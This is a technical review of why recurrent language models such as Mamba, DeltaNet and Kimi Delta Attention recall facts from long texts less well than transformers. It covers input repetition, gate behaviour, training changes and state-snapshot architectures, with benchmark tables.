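
Arora and colleagues analyse the effect of repeating the input using a problem called set disjointness. A model reads a list A and then a list B, and must determine whether they share any element. Suppose A is a document with 1,000 facts and B is a question about one of them. If the model reads them once, it has to store all 1,000 facts before it sees the question. If it reads both lists twice, it can store B at the end of the first pass and compare it with each element of A during the second, so the state needs to grow only with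 the shorter list. Arora and colleagues prove that a state of this size is also necessary, up to a constant factor, for any fixed number of readings. Repetition therefore doesn't help a model compare two long documents.

Across 16 public models and six tasks that require finding a detail in a text, reading twice raised the average score by 11.0 points. The paper describes all 16 models as recurrent, but its results include two transformers, which gained 8.6 and 10.0 points. The table shows three models, each with 1.3 billion weights and trained on the same 50 billion tokens.

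| Model | Read once | Read twice |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 47.8 | 57.8 |
| Based | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| Mamba | 34.7 | 46.5 |

Arora and colleagues emphasise that the Based model reading twice beats the transformer reading once. When Mamba and the transformer both read twice, the transformer's lead shrinks only from 13.1 to 11.3 points.

A transformer keeps every token, so limited capacity can't explain its gain from a repeated prompt. The explanation is also doubtful for the recurrent models, because the texts were short. Passages in SQuAD, one of the six tasks, average 152 tokens, yet the 2.8-billion-weight Mamba improved from 43.9 to 59.4 on it. Even the longest inputs were only about 1,000 tokens before repetition. Most of the benefit probably comes from making the task clearer and from letting the model process each sentence after reading the question. The test also doesn't isolate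 the effect of repetition, because in several tasks the doubled prompts put the question before the first copy of the text too.

Repeating the prompt doubles the reading time, but a recurrent model is still fast. At 32,768 tokens, Based read a doubled prompt in 9.0 milliseconds per batch, while a well-optimised attention layer took 107.8 milliseconds to read the original. Repetition can also cause new errors. These models had no training in following instructions, and sometimes they wrote the document out again. For the largest Mamba on SQuAD, errors of this kind rose from 5.5% to 32.9% of all answers, though total errors still fell. Doubling also pushes more prompts past the training length, where Chen and colleagues found that Mamba-2 breaks down. Nobody seems to have tested the two effects together.

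Arora and colleagues also built the second reading into a model, JRT-RNN. Its linear attention first sums the key-value products of the whole prompt, and every position then reads from that total. A token at the start of a document can therefore draw on a question at the end, and later layers can store it accordingly. This takes only 1.24 times as long as an ordinary reading, but the model must be trained this way from the start. At 1.3 billion weights, it averaged 49.5, compared with 51.4 for a transformer and 42.6 for Based. During training, it reads a region of 1,024 tokens this way. On 2,000-token regulatory documents from the FDA, it scored 55.2, compared with 79.7 for the transformer.

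### When the question comes first and the model still fails

Both the theory and the lookup tests by Jelassi and colleagues suggest that a recurrent model should do well if it has the question before it reads. Their small models, trained on exactly this task, succeeded. But the gate kept the large Mamba-2 models that Yarden and colleagues tested on phone books from doing well.

In Mamba-2, the same value controls how much a head forgets and how strongly the current token enters the state. The layer computes this value from the token's vector, so it can let in the right phone number and keep the others mostly out only if that vector reflects whether the entry matches the question. Yarden and colleagues found that putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-weight model's accuracy on long phone books.

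Copying the gate values for the number's ten digits from the marked version into the unmarked one raised accuracy almost to the marked level. The reverse swap lowered it to the unmarked level. Scaling up the gates for those ten digits gave nearly perfect accuracy. So the state had room for the number and the model could read it back out, but the model had not written it strongly enough.

Information about which entry is the right one arrives too late in the stack of layers. With the marker, a simple classifier could tell the right entry from the others after one or two layers. Without the marker, that was possible only after nearly ten layers, and the gates reflected the difference only several layers later. The writes that matter most for retrieval happen in the early and middle layers, so many of those layers had already processed the number as if it were any other. Even with the marker,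 accuracy declined on longer phone books, but more slowly.

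## Is the recall gap caused by too little state or by training?

Recurrent models lose phone numbers that would fit into their state many times over, so too little state can't fully explain the recall gap. Lindqvist and Orvieto make the strongest case for blaming training. They measure how much a layer can hold when trained only on recall, and find that ordinary language models use only a little of that capacity. They then recover part of the difference by changing the training but not the state size.

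Their 340-million-parameter language models all trained on 15 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. One model uses softmax attention, and the others use Gated Linear Attention, DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention. The rest of the design is the same, so differences in recall should come from how the layers store and look up information.

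### Recall in ordinary text

To find places in ordinary text where a model has to recall something, Arora and colleagues looked for rare pairs of neighbouring tokens that appear again in the same text. In one of their examples, a story mentions a bistro called the Maison Bergey, and the name comes up again more than 700 tokens later. After the second "Maison", a transformer correctly predicted "Ber", while an RWKV model predicted "Bl".

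Lindqvist and Orvieto count a pair as rare if it occurs at most 1,250 times in 10 billion tokens, so a model is unlikely to know it from training. In 16 million tokens of unseen text, 1.7% of tokens complete a rare pair that has already appeared. Only 0.3% complete one that first appeared at least 512 tokens earlier.

The table compares the models' loss on these tokens, in nats. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The last four columns show how much higher each recurrent model's loss is than the softmax model's.

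| Tokens | Share of text | Softmax loss | DeltaNet | Gated Linear Attention | Gated DeltaNet | Kimi Delta Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare pair, repeated after 512 tokens or more | 0.3% | 1.45 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.39 | +0.33 |
| Rare pair, repeated sooner | 1.4% | 0.77 | +0.12 | +0.15 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Everything else | 98.3% | 2.39 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

On distant repeats, the softmax model typically gives the right token 1.4 to 1.7 times as much probability as the recurrent models do. But these tokens are so rare that closing the gap completely would lower a recurrent model's average training loss of about 2.4 nats by at most 0.0016 nats, or less than 0.1%.

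The choice of training text affects how often a model has to recall anything. Arora and colleagues counted 6.4% of tokens as repeated rare pairs in the Pile, which is older and more varied than FineWeb-Edu. Lindqvist and Orvieto, using the tokenizer from their own models, counted 3.8% in a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts, more than twice the share in FineWeb-Edu.

The gap also depends on the token just before the one being recalled. When a rare token returns after 512 or more tokens, the recurrent models' loss is 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher than the softmax model's if the preceding token is the same as the first time, but only 0.02 to 0.20 nats higher if it is different. Softmax attention is therefore much better at exact lookup, but the models are nearly equal when they have to infer from the general sense of the text that a name is likely to return.

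This helps explain why recall gaps can disappear on question-answering tests. Across four such tests, the softmax model averages 29.3% and Kimi Delta Attention 30.2%. On SWDE and FDA, where the prompt usually repeats a label from the document, the softmax model scores 52.1% and Kimi Delta Attention 21.0%.

Lindqvist and Orvieto then replaced each question with the four words that come just before the answer in the document. A question about who played the Goblin King in the film *Labyrinth* becomes "Goblin King (played by". This raised most scores, especially on question answering, and revealed a gap that grows with the length of the input:

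| Test | Input length (tokens) | Softmax attention | Kimi Delta Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 306 | 74.0% | 64.3% |
| DROP | 309 | 67.7% | 57.1% |
| TriviaQA | 346 | 84.0% | 70.3% |
| SWDE | 1,302 | 65.8% | 36.7% |
| Natural Questions | 1,832 | 48.9% | 18.8% |
| FDA | 2,271 | 69.5% | 14.3% |

To check that the answers came from the document, each one was replaced with a random phrase, so that David Bowie became "Syrup Check". With the four-word prompt on TriviaQA, the softmax model gave the replacement phrase 73.8% of the time and Kimi Delta Attention 60.3%. With the original question, the rates were 16.4% and 14.4%.

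### How much one layer can hold

Lindqvist and Orvieto next trained small models on MQAR alone, with state sizes of 256, 1,024 and 4,096. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, plain linear attention and DeltaNet recalled about one pair for every 32 state entries. Linear attention recalled about one for every 36 when the vocabulary was 32,768 tokens. Changing the number of weights from 0.27 million to 4.4 million, or the number of heads from 1 to 16, made little difference if the state size stayed the same. Koren and colleagues also derived that recall is proportional to state size for Mamba.

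By this rule, one layer of the language models, with its 131,072 state entries, should recall about 3,600 pairs. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested this by training a single layer of that size and gradually increasing the number of pairs to 4,096, in a text of 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet recalled 3,442 of them and plain linear attention recalled 3,018. A 4,096-token text contains only 4,095 pairs of neighbouring tokens, so a single layer could in principle remember most of them, and the language models have 20 layers.

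*Just read twice* takes the opposite view, that limited memory causes the recall gap. Arora and colleagues trained models on their list-comparison problem, with up to 1,024 elements in each list. Models did worse when the longer list came first, and the penalty tended to be larger for smaller states. This is good evidence that a state can be too small for a long list of random items, but it doesn't show that a language model's much larger task-free capacity runs out on a few thousand tokens of prose.

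A single layer can also copy random tokens, about one for every 30 state entries. In the largest version of this test, each layer had 131,072 state entries to copy 4,096 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000. Plain linear attention got 91.4% right, DeltaNet 90.4% and Gated DeltaNet 88.0%. Kimi Delta Attention got only 48.5%, although it was the best of the four recurrent language models on most recall tests.

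The forget gates explain Kimi Delta Attention's poor result. In 44% of the rows of its state, the trained forget factors erased half the content in less than one token, so only about 72 of the 128 rows in each head could hold anything for long. Gated DeltaNet, which has a single factor per head, learned to keep its state almost unchanged for over a billion tokens. Kimi Delta Attention's formula allows the same setting, so the layer had storage that training failed to use. Lindqvist and Orvieto inspected only one training run of each model, so the learned forget factors could vary between runs.

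### What language models learn to copy

A trained language model might still be able to use its capacity when the text requires it. To test this, Lindqvist and Orvieto gave their DeltaNet and softmax models a passage of ordinary text twice in a row and measured how many tokens of the second copy they predicted correctly. Under teacher forcing, the models could guess about half of the second copy from the wording alone.

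With a passage of 2,048 tokens, the softmax model got 95.4% of the copy right and DeltaNet got 56%. With 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet scored about 50%, no better than it did without the first copy. The softmax model scored only 33% at that length because the passage and its copy together are twice as long as its training texts.

They then trained both models further on copying alone, with passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. DeltaNet's accuracy at 4,096 tokens rose to 99.8%, and the softmax model copied perfectly. Beyond that length, the softmax model's accuracy fell to 3% at 8,192 tokens, while DeltaNet's declined gradually to 62% at 16,384. More training on passages of up to 16,384 tokens raised DeltaNet's accuracy to 98% at that length and 77% at 32,768.

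DeltaNet's state was the same size before and after this training, so it must already have had room for the passage. But the extra training made DeltaNet a much worse language model, reducing its accuracy at predicting unseen text from 49.4% to 22.4%.

### Repeated sentences and a reweighted loss

The next step was to reward recall during language-model training without giving up so much general skill. Lindqvist and Orvieto made two changes in the last 20% of training, while the learning rate was falling.

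**Sentence repetition** copies passages averaging about 64 tokens from a training text and inserts them at later sentence boundaries in the same text. When copies make up about 10% of the tokens, the share of tokens that complete a repeated rare pair rises from 1.7% to 2.86%. The copies replace new text, so the total amount of training stays the same.

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and Lampinen, 2025) studies how transformers learn to attend to a single earlier token, which tends to happen suddenly during training. Repetition in the training data made this happen much sooner, both in a simplified mathematical model and in associative-recall tests.

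**A reweighted loss** gives more influence to tokens that a model predicts better when it can see further back. The usual loss is an average of −ln p over all tokens. The new version is a weighted average:

L = −Σ_i w_i ln p_full(y_i) / Σ_i w_i

w_i = min(e^Δ_i, 5) if Δ_i > 1 and i − s_i ≥ 128, and w_i = 1 otherwise

Δ_i = ln p_full(y_i) − ln p_short(y_i)

- y_i is the correct token at position i.
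- p_full(y_i) is the probability the model gives that token after reading the whole text up to that point.
- p_short(y_i) is the probability the same model gives it after reading only a short stretch, because the model's record restarts every 512 tokens.
- s_i is the position of the last restart, so i − s_i is how far the short reading reaches back.
- Δ_i is the gain from the longer context, in nats.
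- w_i is the influence of token i on the loss.

The quantity e^Δ_i is the ratio of the two probabilities. If the model gives a name a probability of 0.3 with the whole text and 0.1 with the short stretch, the ratio is 3, and the name counts three times as much as an ordinary token. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, the gain is 0.69 nats, below the threshold of 1, so the name counts the same as an ordinary token. Ratios above 5 count as 5. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the average influence of a token at one.

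The rule needs one extra pass through the model for the short readings. It is a variant of LongCE, which has no threshold. *RWKV-X* (2025) had already used LongCE to train a hybrid model, based on RWKV-7, on texts of 64,000 tokens. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) compared a range of token-weighting schemes and found that uneven weights improve long-text understanding in language models more generally. The model that provides the short-context scores can be much smaller than the model being trained.

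In Lindqvist and Orvieto's tests, LongCE improved recall by about the same amount with or without a threshold, but loss on unseen text rose by 0.033 nats with the threshold and by 0.087 without it. Giving repeated rare pairs five times the normal influence considerably lowered the loss on those pairs, but raised the average over the six recall tasks by only 1.9 points, compared with 6.2 for the thresholded loss.

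If a model hasn't yet learned to use a distant clue, its two probabilities for the token are the same, so the reweighted loss gives that token no extra weight. Sentence repetition doesn't depend on what the model can already do, which may be why the two methods help with different tests.

### Results

The table shows average accuracy on the two extraction tests and the four question-answering tests, all with the original prompts. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, and lower is better. The perplexity values here are averaged over two standard text collections.

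| Model | Training | Extraction | Question answering | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Delta Attention | Standard | 21.0% | 30.2% | 27.8 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Repetition, last 20% | 31.1% | 30.7% | 28.2 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Reweighted loss, last 20% | 29.5% | 35.2% | 29.2 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Both, last 20% | 39.1% | 35.1% | 29.7 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Both, from the start | 48.9% | 36.2% | 29.6 |
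| Softmax attention | Standard | 52.1% | 29.3% | 30.7 |
| Softmax attention | Both, last 20% | 65.4% | 36.1% | 32.8 |

Together, the two changes raised the four recurrent models' average scores by 18.5 points on extraction and 5.2 on question answering, and increased their average perplexity by 2.0. On distant repeats of rare pairs, all four then had a slightly lower loss than the softmax model with standard training.

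Training with both changes from the start brought Kimi Delta Attention close to the standard softmax model on extraction, with no larger increase in perplexity. Smaller models, with about 60 million weights, also benefited from starting early. Repeating sentences throughout training raised their accuracy with four-word prompts by 21.4 points, compared with 8.0 when repetition began in the last tenth of training. Loss on unseen text rose by 0.029 nats in both cases. More repetition gave diminishing returns, and recall was worse when 58% of the text was copied than when 22% was.

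### Earlier remedies

Other researchers had already improved recall through training, and their results also suggest that poor training made recurrent models look less capable than they are.

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, did more than 3,000 training runs and found that recurrent models are extremely sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. On MQAR, Mamba scored near zero at most learning rates and almost perfectly at a few. The rates that Arora and colleagues had tried could miss all the good ones. With a finer search, Mamba solved the task on sequences much longer than its layers were wide, which earlier results had suggested it couldn't do. Transformers did well across a broad range of rates.

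The starting weights matter too. Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, set Mamba's initial weights so that its layers behave almost like linear attention. The method has two main parts:

- The decay starts very close to 1, so the state keeps nearly everything at first.
- The matrices that produce keys and queries start out similar, so a query tends to match an earlier key for the same content.

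For Mamba-2, they also set the short convolution to pass its input through unchanged. None of these changes enlarges the state or increases training compute.

With the usual starting weights, making Mamba-2's state larger barely increased the length of the strings it could copy. With the new starting weights, the length grew roughly in proportion to the state, and a model with 32 numbers per channel did about as well as one with 512 and the usual weights. Models with the new weights could learn to copy strings of about 4,000 tokens, while those with the usual weights struggled with 1,000. But they still couldn't copy strings much longer than those they had trained on. All of these models trained directly on synthetic tasks, so the results don't show whether the method helps a language model. Some layers of a public Mamba model had developed a similar structure, which suggests that large-scale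 training can sometimes produce it without the new starting weights.

Blouir, Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Birdie* that predicting the next token rarely requires long-range recall, because nearby words are usually enough and data preparation removes repeated text. They trained models on a mix of ordinary prediction and exercises such as copying a passage, putting shuffled text back in order, filling in gaps and finding the text between two given markers. A small model adjusted the mix during training by predicting which exercises would help most.

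Their models have 1.4 billion weights and were trained on 32 billion tokens. The recurrent one, Hawk, also reads the prompt backwards in half of its layers, using half of the state for each direction. The table shows how often each model's answer on SQuAD contained the correct answer.

| Training | Hawk | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 16.6% | 63.6% |
| Birdie, reading forwards only | 27.2% | Not tested |
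| Birdie | 55.8% | 76.1% |

Most of Hawk's gain depended on reading in both directions, so the exercises alone don't explain it. In a second test, models were briefly trained to look up numbers in a phone book, then tested on phone books of 750 to 800 entries. Hawk couldn't find even one number after next-token training, but after Birdie it always succeeded when asked for just one. Its accuracy dropped as it was asked for more numbers, up to 32, while the transformers stayed accurate.

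Blouir and colleagues couldn't get the method to work on models that had already been trained in the usual way. Lindqvist and Orvieto's milder changes worked when made late in training, although they worked better when made from the start.

### What better training did not fix

Lindqvist and Orvieto compare their improved recurrent models mainly with a softmax model that had standard training. This shows that a recurrent model can reach a level of recall people already find useful. It says less about what causes the gap, because the softmax model improved as well. The table compares models that had the same training, using the average of the four recurrent models:

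| Advantage of softmax attention | Standard training | Both changes, last 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on distant repeats of rare pairs | 0.44 nats | 0.29 nats |
| Extraction | 36 points | 31 points |
| Question answering | 1.4 points | 3.0 points |

The changes in training removed about a third of the gap on distant repeats, little of the gap on extraction and none on question answering. Kimi Delta Attention did much better when trained with both changes from the start, but there is no softmax model with the same training for comparison. The softmax model also learned to recall under the standard loss, which rewards recall just as weakly for every model. That weak reward therefore can't explain the whole gap, and neither can the state filling up at these lengths.

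The rest of the gap probably comes from how easily each kind of layer learns to pick out one item. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) traced retrieval to a few attention heads, which work in pairs, in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*. One head condenses each segment of the text into the segment's last token, and another picks out the segment it needs. Recurrent models develop a similar mechanism, but their heads spread their attention more smoothly over the text and can't switch as sharply from one token to the next.

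The effect appears even on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in which the options come just before the model's answer. Removing one of these heads from a cut-down version of the transformer Llama-3.1 reduced its score from 66% to 25%, the level of random guessing. Recurrent models are known to do poorly on this exam, and limited storage is an unlikely reason because the options are so close to the answer. When Bick and colleagues replaced a single retrieval head in a trained recurrent model with an attention head, the score rose more than when they placed attention anywhere else.

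Lindqvist and Orvieto's needle tests were also less encouraging than the averages suggest, because some scores fell sharply. For Kimi Delta Attention, the share of complete answers it got right, averaged over texts of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, rose from 37.2% to 39.3% with both changes late in training, and to 54.4% with both from the start. But Gated DeltaNet's score on S2 at 4,000 tokens fell from 48% to 21% with sentence repetition and to 0% with both changes. The Kimi Delta Attention model with both changes from the start scored 99% on S2 at 2,000 tokens, 40% at 4,000 and 97% at 8,000, which is hard to explain by a state that gradually fills up.

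Accuracy on single tokens varied far less. In the S2 test that Gated DeltaNet failed completely, it predicted 88% of the answer's tokens when given the correct earlier ones. So the state often contained the needle, but the model didn't reliably start the answer correctly or finish it without an error. Adding a colon to the end of the prompt, or using the exact words that came before the needle, changed some scores by tens of points.

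S3, which uses 32-character identifiers, stayed difficult. At 4,000 tokens, the two changes together raised the softmax model from 19% to 87%, while Kimi Delta Attention reached only 12% when trained with both from the start. When the filler consisted of needles, the recurrent models almost never answered correctly, however they were trained, while the softmax model scored up to 99% on the version with numbers. A text of this length holds at most a few hundred such needles, far fewer than the thousands of pairs a single layer can store. This again suggests that the recurrent models have trouble separating similar keys.

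### Texts of 100,000 tokens

These models were trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, and the longest needle tests had 8,000. The size of the state could matter much more at 100,000 tokens. Each layer can recall about 3,600 pairs by the one-in-36 rule, and the 20 layers together about 73,000 if their capacities add up. A text of 100,000 tokens has more neighbouring pairs than that. The model wouldn't need to store them all, but it would have to select which ones to keep before the question appeared.

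One of Lindqvist and Orvieto's smaller experiments hints that recall gets harder as a text goes on, even when the fact is no further away. They tested how accurately a 60-million-weight model could copy a random passage from 512 tokens back. With 20% repeated text in training, accuracy rose from 18% to 45% near position 1,024, but only from 10% to 18% near position 4,080. Growing interference could explain part of this difference, but not all of it, because accuracy at the later position rose to 31% when both copies began at the start of a sentence, as they had in training.

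Long texts also contain enough material for a model to learn long-range recall, if it trains on them. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) found that in government reports of about 32,000 tokens, a reference model predicted 1.42% of tokens well with the full text but much worse with only the last 4,096 tokens. These tokens are defined differently from repeated rare pairs, but their share is similarly small, so the ordinary loss would probably reward this kind of recall just as weakly.

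Evidence from longer inputs is hard to interpret because the models have usually trained on much shorter ones. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) reports that the recall of Gated DeltaNet declines on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and attributes this to a saturated state. But the model had trained on texts of 2,000 tokens, and might have failed on longer ones however large its state was.

Softmax models can fail even more abruptly in the same situation. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) tested models that write text a block at a time and were trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens. At that length, all of them almost always found a hidden passkey. At 2,000 tokens, the softmax model found 12% of the passkeys and Mamba found 76%. At 16,000 tokens, they found 0% and 22%. The softmax model still had every token in its cache, so lack of storage can't have caused its failure.

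To separate the two causes at 100,000 tokens, researchers would need to train models on texts of that length, vary the state size and the reward for recall independently, and give a softmax model the same training. Lindqvist and Orvieto varied the training of their language models but kept the state at one size. Most work on larger states varied the state size but not the training, so better training might have produced some of the same recall gains with the smaller state.

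## What changes when a recurrent model keeps snapshots of its state?

A recurrent model can't recover a fact that a forget gate or a later write has erased from its state. If the model saves snapshots of its state as it processes the text, it can still read the old versions later. Memory use then grows with the input, though usually more slowly than with a key-value cache, because each snapshot covers many tokens.

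### Saving the state of each segment

Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Caching*, describe a way to add snapshots to any recurrent layer. They presented it at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The layer works through a text as follows:

1. It splits the text into segments, for example of 256 tokens each.
2. Within a segment, it updates its state by its ordinary rule.
3. At the end of segment i, it saves the state as a snapshot A_i, which never changes again.
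4. For each new token, it reads the current state S_t and every snapshot with the same query q_t, and adds up the answers, giving each one a weight.

The output is

o_t = g_t S_t^T q_t + Σ_i g_(t,i) A_i^T q_t

where g_t is the weight of the current state and g_(t,i) is the weight of snapshot i. A softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one.

The layer can reset its state at the start of each segment, so that each snapshot covers only that segment, or carry the state over, so that each snapshot covers everything up to that point. Behrouz and colleagues found advantages and drawbacks in both. Resetting keeps facts from other segments out of a snapshot, while carrying the state over keeps an early fact in every later snapshot, though more weakly each time if the layer has a forget gate.

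The method is an ordinary recurrent model when the whole text is one segment, and it becomes a form of softmax attention when each segment is one token and the state is very simple.

### Why a plain sum gains nothing

Suppose the state is a matrix and every weight equals one. The query then comes out of the sum:

o_t = (S_t + Σ_i A_i)^T q_t

The layer can add each snapshot to a single matrix and then discard the snapshot, so its state is still fixed in size. If plain linear attention resets its state at the start of each segment, this matrix equals the state the layer would have had without segments.

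In the toy case from earlier, the key (1, 0) first had the value (5, 2) and later the value (9, 4). If the two writes fall in different segments, a plain sum of the snapshots still returns (14, 6). Weighting the snapshots by 1 and 0 returns (5, 2), and weighting them by 0 and 1 returns (9, 4). These weights have to depend on the current token, so the layer can't add up the snapshots in advance, just as softmax attention can't add up its values in advance.

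Behrouz and colleagues tested the plain sum on Titans, an earlier design from the same group. In Titans, and in the related Deep Linear Attention, the state is the weights of a small neural network rather than a matrix. The layer writes a token by adjusting those weights so that the network's output for the key moves towards the value, and it reads by running the network on the query. A sum of such networks doesn't reduce to a single network, so a plain sum could have helped. On a set of recall tasks, Titans averaged 31.8 without snapshots, 32.4 with a plain sum and 40.5 when the snapshots were weighted according to the token and the segment, so nearly all of the gain came from the weighting.

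According to the recall formula from Koren and colleagues, a state of 21,000 entries recalls about 1% of 4,000 facts stored in it. If those facts are split evenly across 16 snapshots of that size, over 99% of queries succeed, provided the weights select the right snapshot every time. One state 16 times as large would do about as well. Snapshots reach the same total size without longer keys, and their number can keep growing, but the layer has to find the right one.

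### Finding the right snapshot

Memory Caching stores the average of each segment's keys next to the snapshot. For each new token, the layer computes a vector from its input, takes the dot product with every stored average, and applies the softmax to get the weights. When Behrouz and colleagues made the weights depend on the current token alone, the Titans average fell from 40.5 to 33.0.

The average of a segment's keys can hide a single key that matches the query strongly. If one key in a 256-token segment has a dot product of 10 with the query and the others have 0, the average is about 0.04, the same as if every key had a dot product of 0.04. The variance is about 0.39 in the first case and zero in the second. *Multi-State Linear Attention with Generalized Second-Order Routing* (Hwang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces MERLIN, which stores a small extra matrix for each segment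 so that the layer can compute the variance for any query. MERLIN mixes weights based on the average with weights based on the variance. The paper shows that these are the first two terms in an expansion of the total weight that softmax attention would give to the segment. The extra matrices add at most 12.6% to the memory.

Reading every snapshot for every token is slow on long texts. In a sparse version of Memory Caching, each token reads only the few snapshots with the highest scores, and the rest can stay outside the processor's own memory. Another version, Memory Soup, averages the snapshots' numbers with the same weights and then reads the average once. For a matrix state, this gives the same answer as reading each snapshot separately, but for a network like the one in Titans, it doesn't.

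### Segments of 32, 4 and 1

Equal segments produce a record that grows in proportion to the text. Log-linear attention, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Linear Attention*, introduced before Memory Caching, keeps the record much smaller by using short segments for recent tokens and long ones for distant tokens. (A record can also grow by adding compressed rows to a single table, as the next section explains.)

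The segment lengths are powers of two. After 37 tokens, the layer has three states, one for the first 32 tokens, one for the next four, and one for the newest. After 40 tokens, the segments have lengths 32, 4, 2, 1 and 1. When token 41 arrives, the layer merges the last four segments into one of length 8, and the new token starts its own. The layer can't undo a merge, which in plain linear attention means adding the state matrices.

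The layer computes a separate weight for each segment length from the current input, without using the segment's contents. If all the weights are equal, the method reduces to linear attention. Guo and colleagues had too little computing power to try other ways of setting the weights. *Adaptive Memory Decay for Log-Linear Attention* (2026) has since replaced the linear rule with a small neural network.

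Such a small record has poor resolution for the distant past. The oldest segment covers at least about half of the text, and just after a merge at a power of two it covers everything except the newest token. If the text contains 4,000 facts, the oldest state, with 21,000 entries, holds 2,000 or more of them, and the recall formula gives a query for one of these at most a 9% chance of succeeding.

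*Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* (Islam and Cong, 2026) adds a second set of segments that are shortest at the start of the text. For 15 tokens, the ordinary segments have lengths 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the added ones have lengths 1, 2, 4 and 8. Every token except the eighth lies in a segment of at most four tokens in one of the two sets. The added segments never merge or decay.

Islam and Cong compared language models with about 366 million weights, trained on texts of 6,144 tokens. At that length, the average over six needle tests rose from 27.0% with ordinary log-linear attention to 50.0% with both sets, while a transformer scored 58.7%. On MQAR, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 96.1%. MQAR suits this design unusually well because all the pairs come at the start of the sequence, where the added segments are short. Part of the gain could also come from the lack of decay.

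The text can also determine the segments. In *Dynamic Linear Attention* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the layer starts a new state when a token differs enough from the current state, and merges neighbouring states with little new information once it reaches a fixed number of states. That cap makes it a fixed-state model, so the limits from the counting argument apply. Wang and colleagues report better results than log-linear attention on all the tasks they tried. They also argue from a theorem that fixed segments are worse whenever the text changes topic inside a segment, but the theorem only compares upper limits on the error. In the proof's example, each segment's summary is its average, and multiplying that average by the number of tokens gives back the exact sum, so the actual error is zero wherever the boundaries lie.

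### What the snapshots cost

In the language models that Lindqvist and Orvieto trained, one layer's state has 131,072 numbers, as many as its key-value cache would hold for 64 tokens. Saving one snapshot of that layer per segment therefore takes less memory than keeping the cache only if segments are longer than 64 tokens. With segments of 16 tokens, the shortest that Behrouz and colleagues used, the snapshots would take four times as much memory as the cache, and with segments of 512 they would take an eighth as much. In general, a head with keys and values of d numbers has a state of d² numbers and adds 2d numbers to a cache for each token, so the break-even length is d/2 tokens.

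The table applies this to a layer of the same shape. It shows how many numbers are stored per layer, in millions, with the number of states in brackets.

| Tokens read | Key-value cache | Equal segments of 256 | Logarithmic segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 8.4 | 2.1 (16) | 1.7 (13) |
| 16,384 | 33.6 | 8.4 (64) | 2.0 (15) |
| 131,072 | 268 | 67 (512) | 2.4 (18) |
| 1,048,576 | 2,147 | 537 (4,096) | 2.8 (21) |

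The amount of arithmetic follows the same pattern, because the layer multiplies every stored number once when it reads the record. With equal segments of C tokens, a text of N tokens needs on the order of N²/C snapshot reads, which is still quadratic in N, like full attention. For this layer, the constant factor is a quarter of full attention's when C is 256. Logarithmic segments need only on the order of N log N reads. With equal segments, reading only a few chosen snapshots per token avoids most of the reading arithmetic, but the layer still has to store every snapshot and compare each token with every segment's summary.

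The counting argument shows that a record whose size grows logarithmically with the length of the text can't hold all of a long random text. Saving a snapshot after each equal-length segment keeps a constant number of entries per token, so the argument doesn't rule out full recall in that case.

### Routing queries to snapshots in MARCH

*MARCH* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of a Gated DeltaNet layer's state every 512 tokens and never resets the state. To describe each snapshot, it inserts a marker position after every 512 tokens and lets the network learn the description, rather than averaging keys.

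All markers start with the same learned vector. At each layer, a marker reads the snapshot saved at its position, and the layer adds the result to the marker's vector. The next layer can then turn that vector into a routing key of 64 numbers that reflects what the snapshot contains. In the first layer, the markers are still identical, so their routing keys are too, and the layer can only average the snapshots. The markers don't change the recurrent state.

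Each ordinary token produces a routing query. The layer compares it with the routing keys of all earlier snapshots and with a "null" option that stands for an empty state, and a softmax turns the scores into weights π_(t,i). The output is

o_t = S_t^T q_t + Σ_i π_(t,i) A_i^T q_t

Unlike in Memory Caching, the current state always counts in full, and the snapshots only add to it. If no snapshot is relevant, the null option can take nearly all the weight. Removing that option lowered the average over six needle tests and three lengths from 51.3% to 46.0%.

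### Needle tests

Behrouz and colleagues trained their models on texts of 16,000 tokens, and the table gives the percentage of needles found at that length. Both kinds of snapshot model use weights that depend on the content of the segments, so they should differ mainly in segment lengths.

| Model | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Linear Attention | 44.0 | 28.2 | 4.0 |
| With logarithmic segments | 70.4 | 18.0 | 6.0 |
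| With equal segments | 82.4 | 54.8 | 18.2 |
| Titans | 100 | 75.4 | 21.2 |
| With logarithmic segments | 100 | 74.8 | 24.2 |
| With equal segments | 100 | 88.2 | 32.2 |
| Transformer | 79.8 | 94.2 | 40.8 |

Equal segments roughly doubled Deep Linear Attention's score on S2, but the transformer still found many more needles. For Titans, equal segments closed about two thirds of the gap with the transformer. Logarithmic segments didn't help on S2 at this length. Behrouz and colleagues attribute this to the oldest segment, which compresses some 8,000 tokens into one state. Reading only selected snapshots gave smaller gains, to 37.6% for Deep Linear Attention and 79.6% for Titans.

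Guo and colleagues' original version of log-linear attention shows a similar pattern. It raised Mamba-2's score on S2 from 28.0% to 68.2% at 8,000 tokens, but lowered it from 18.6% to 12.8% at 16,000 tokens.

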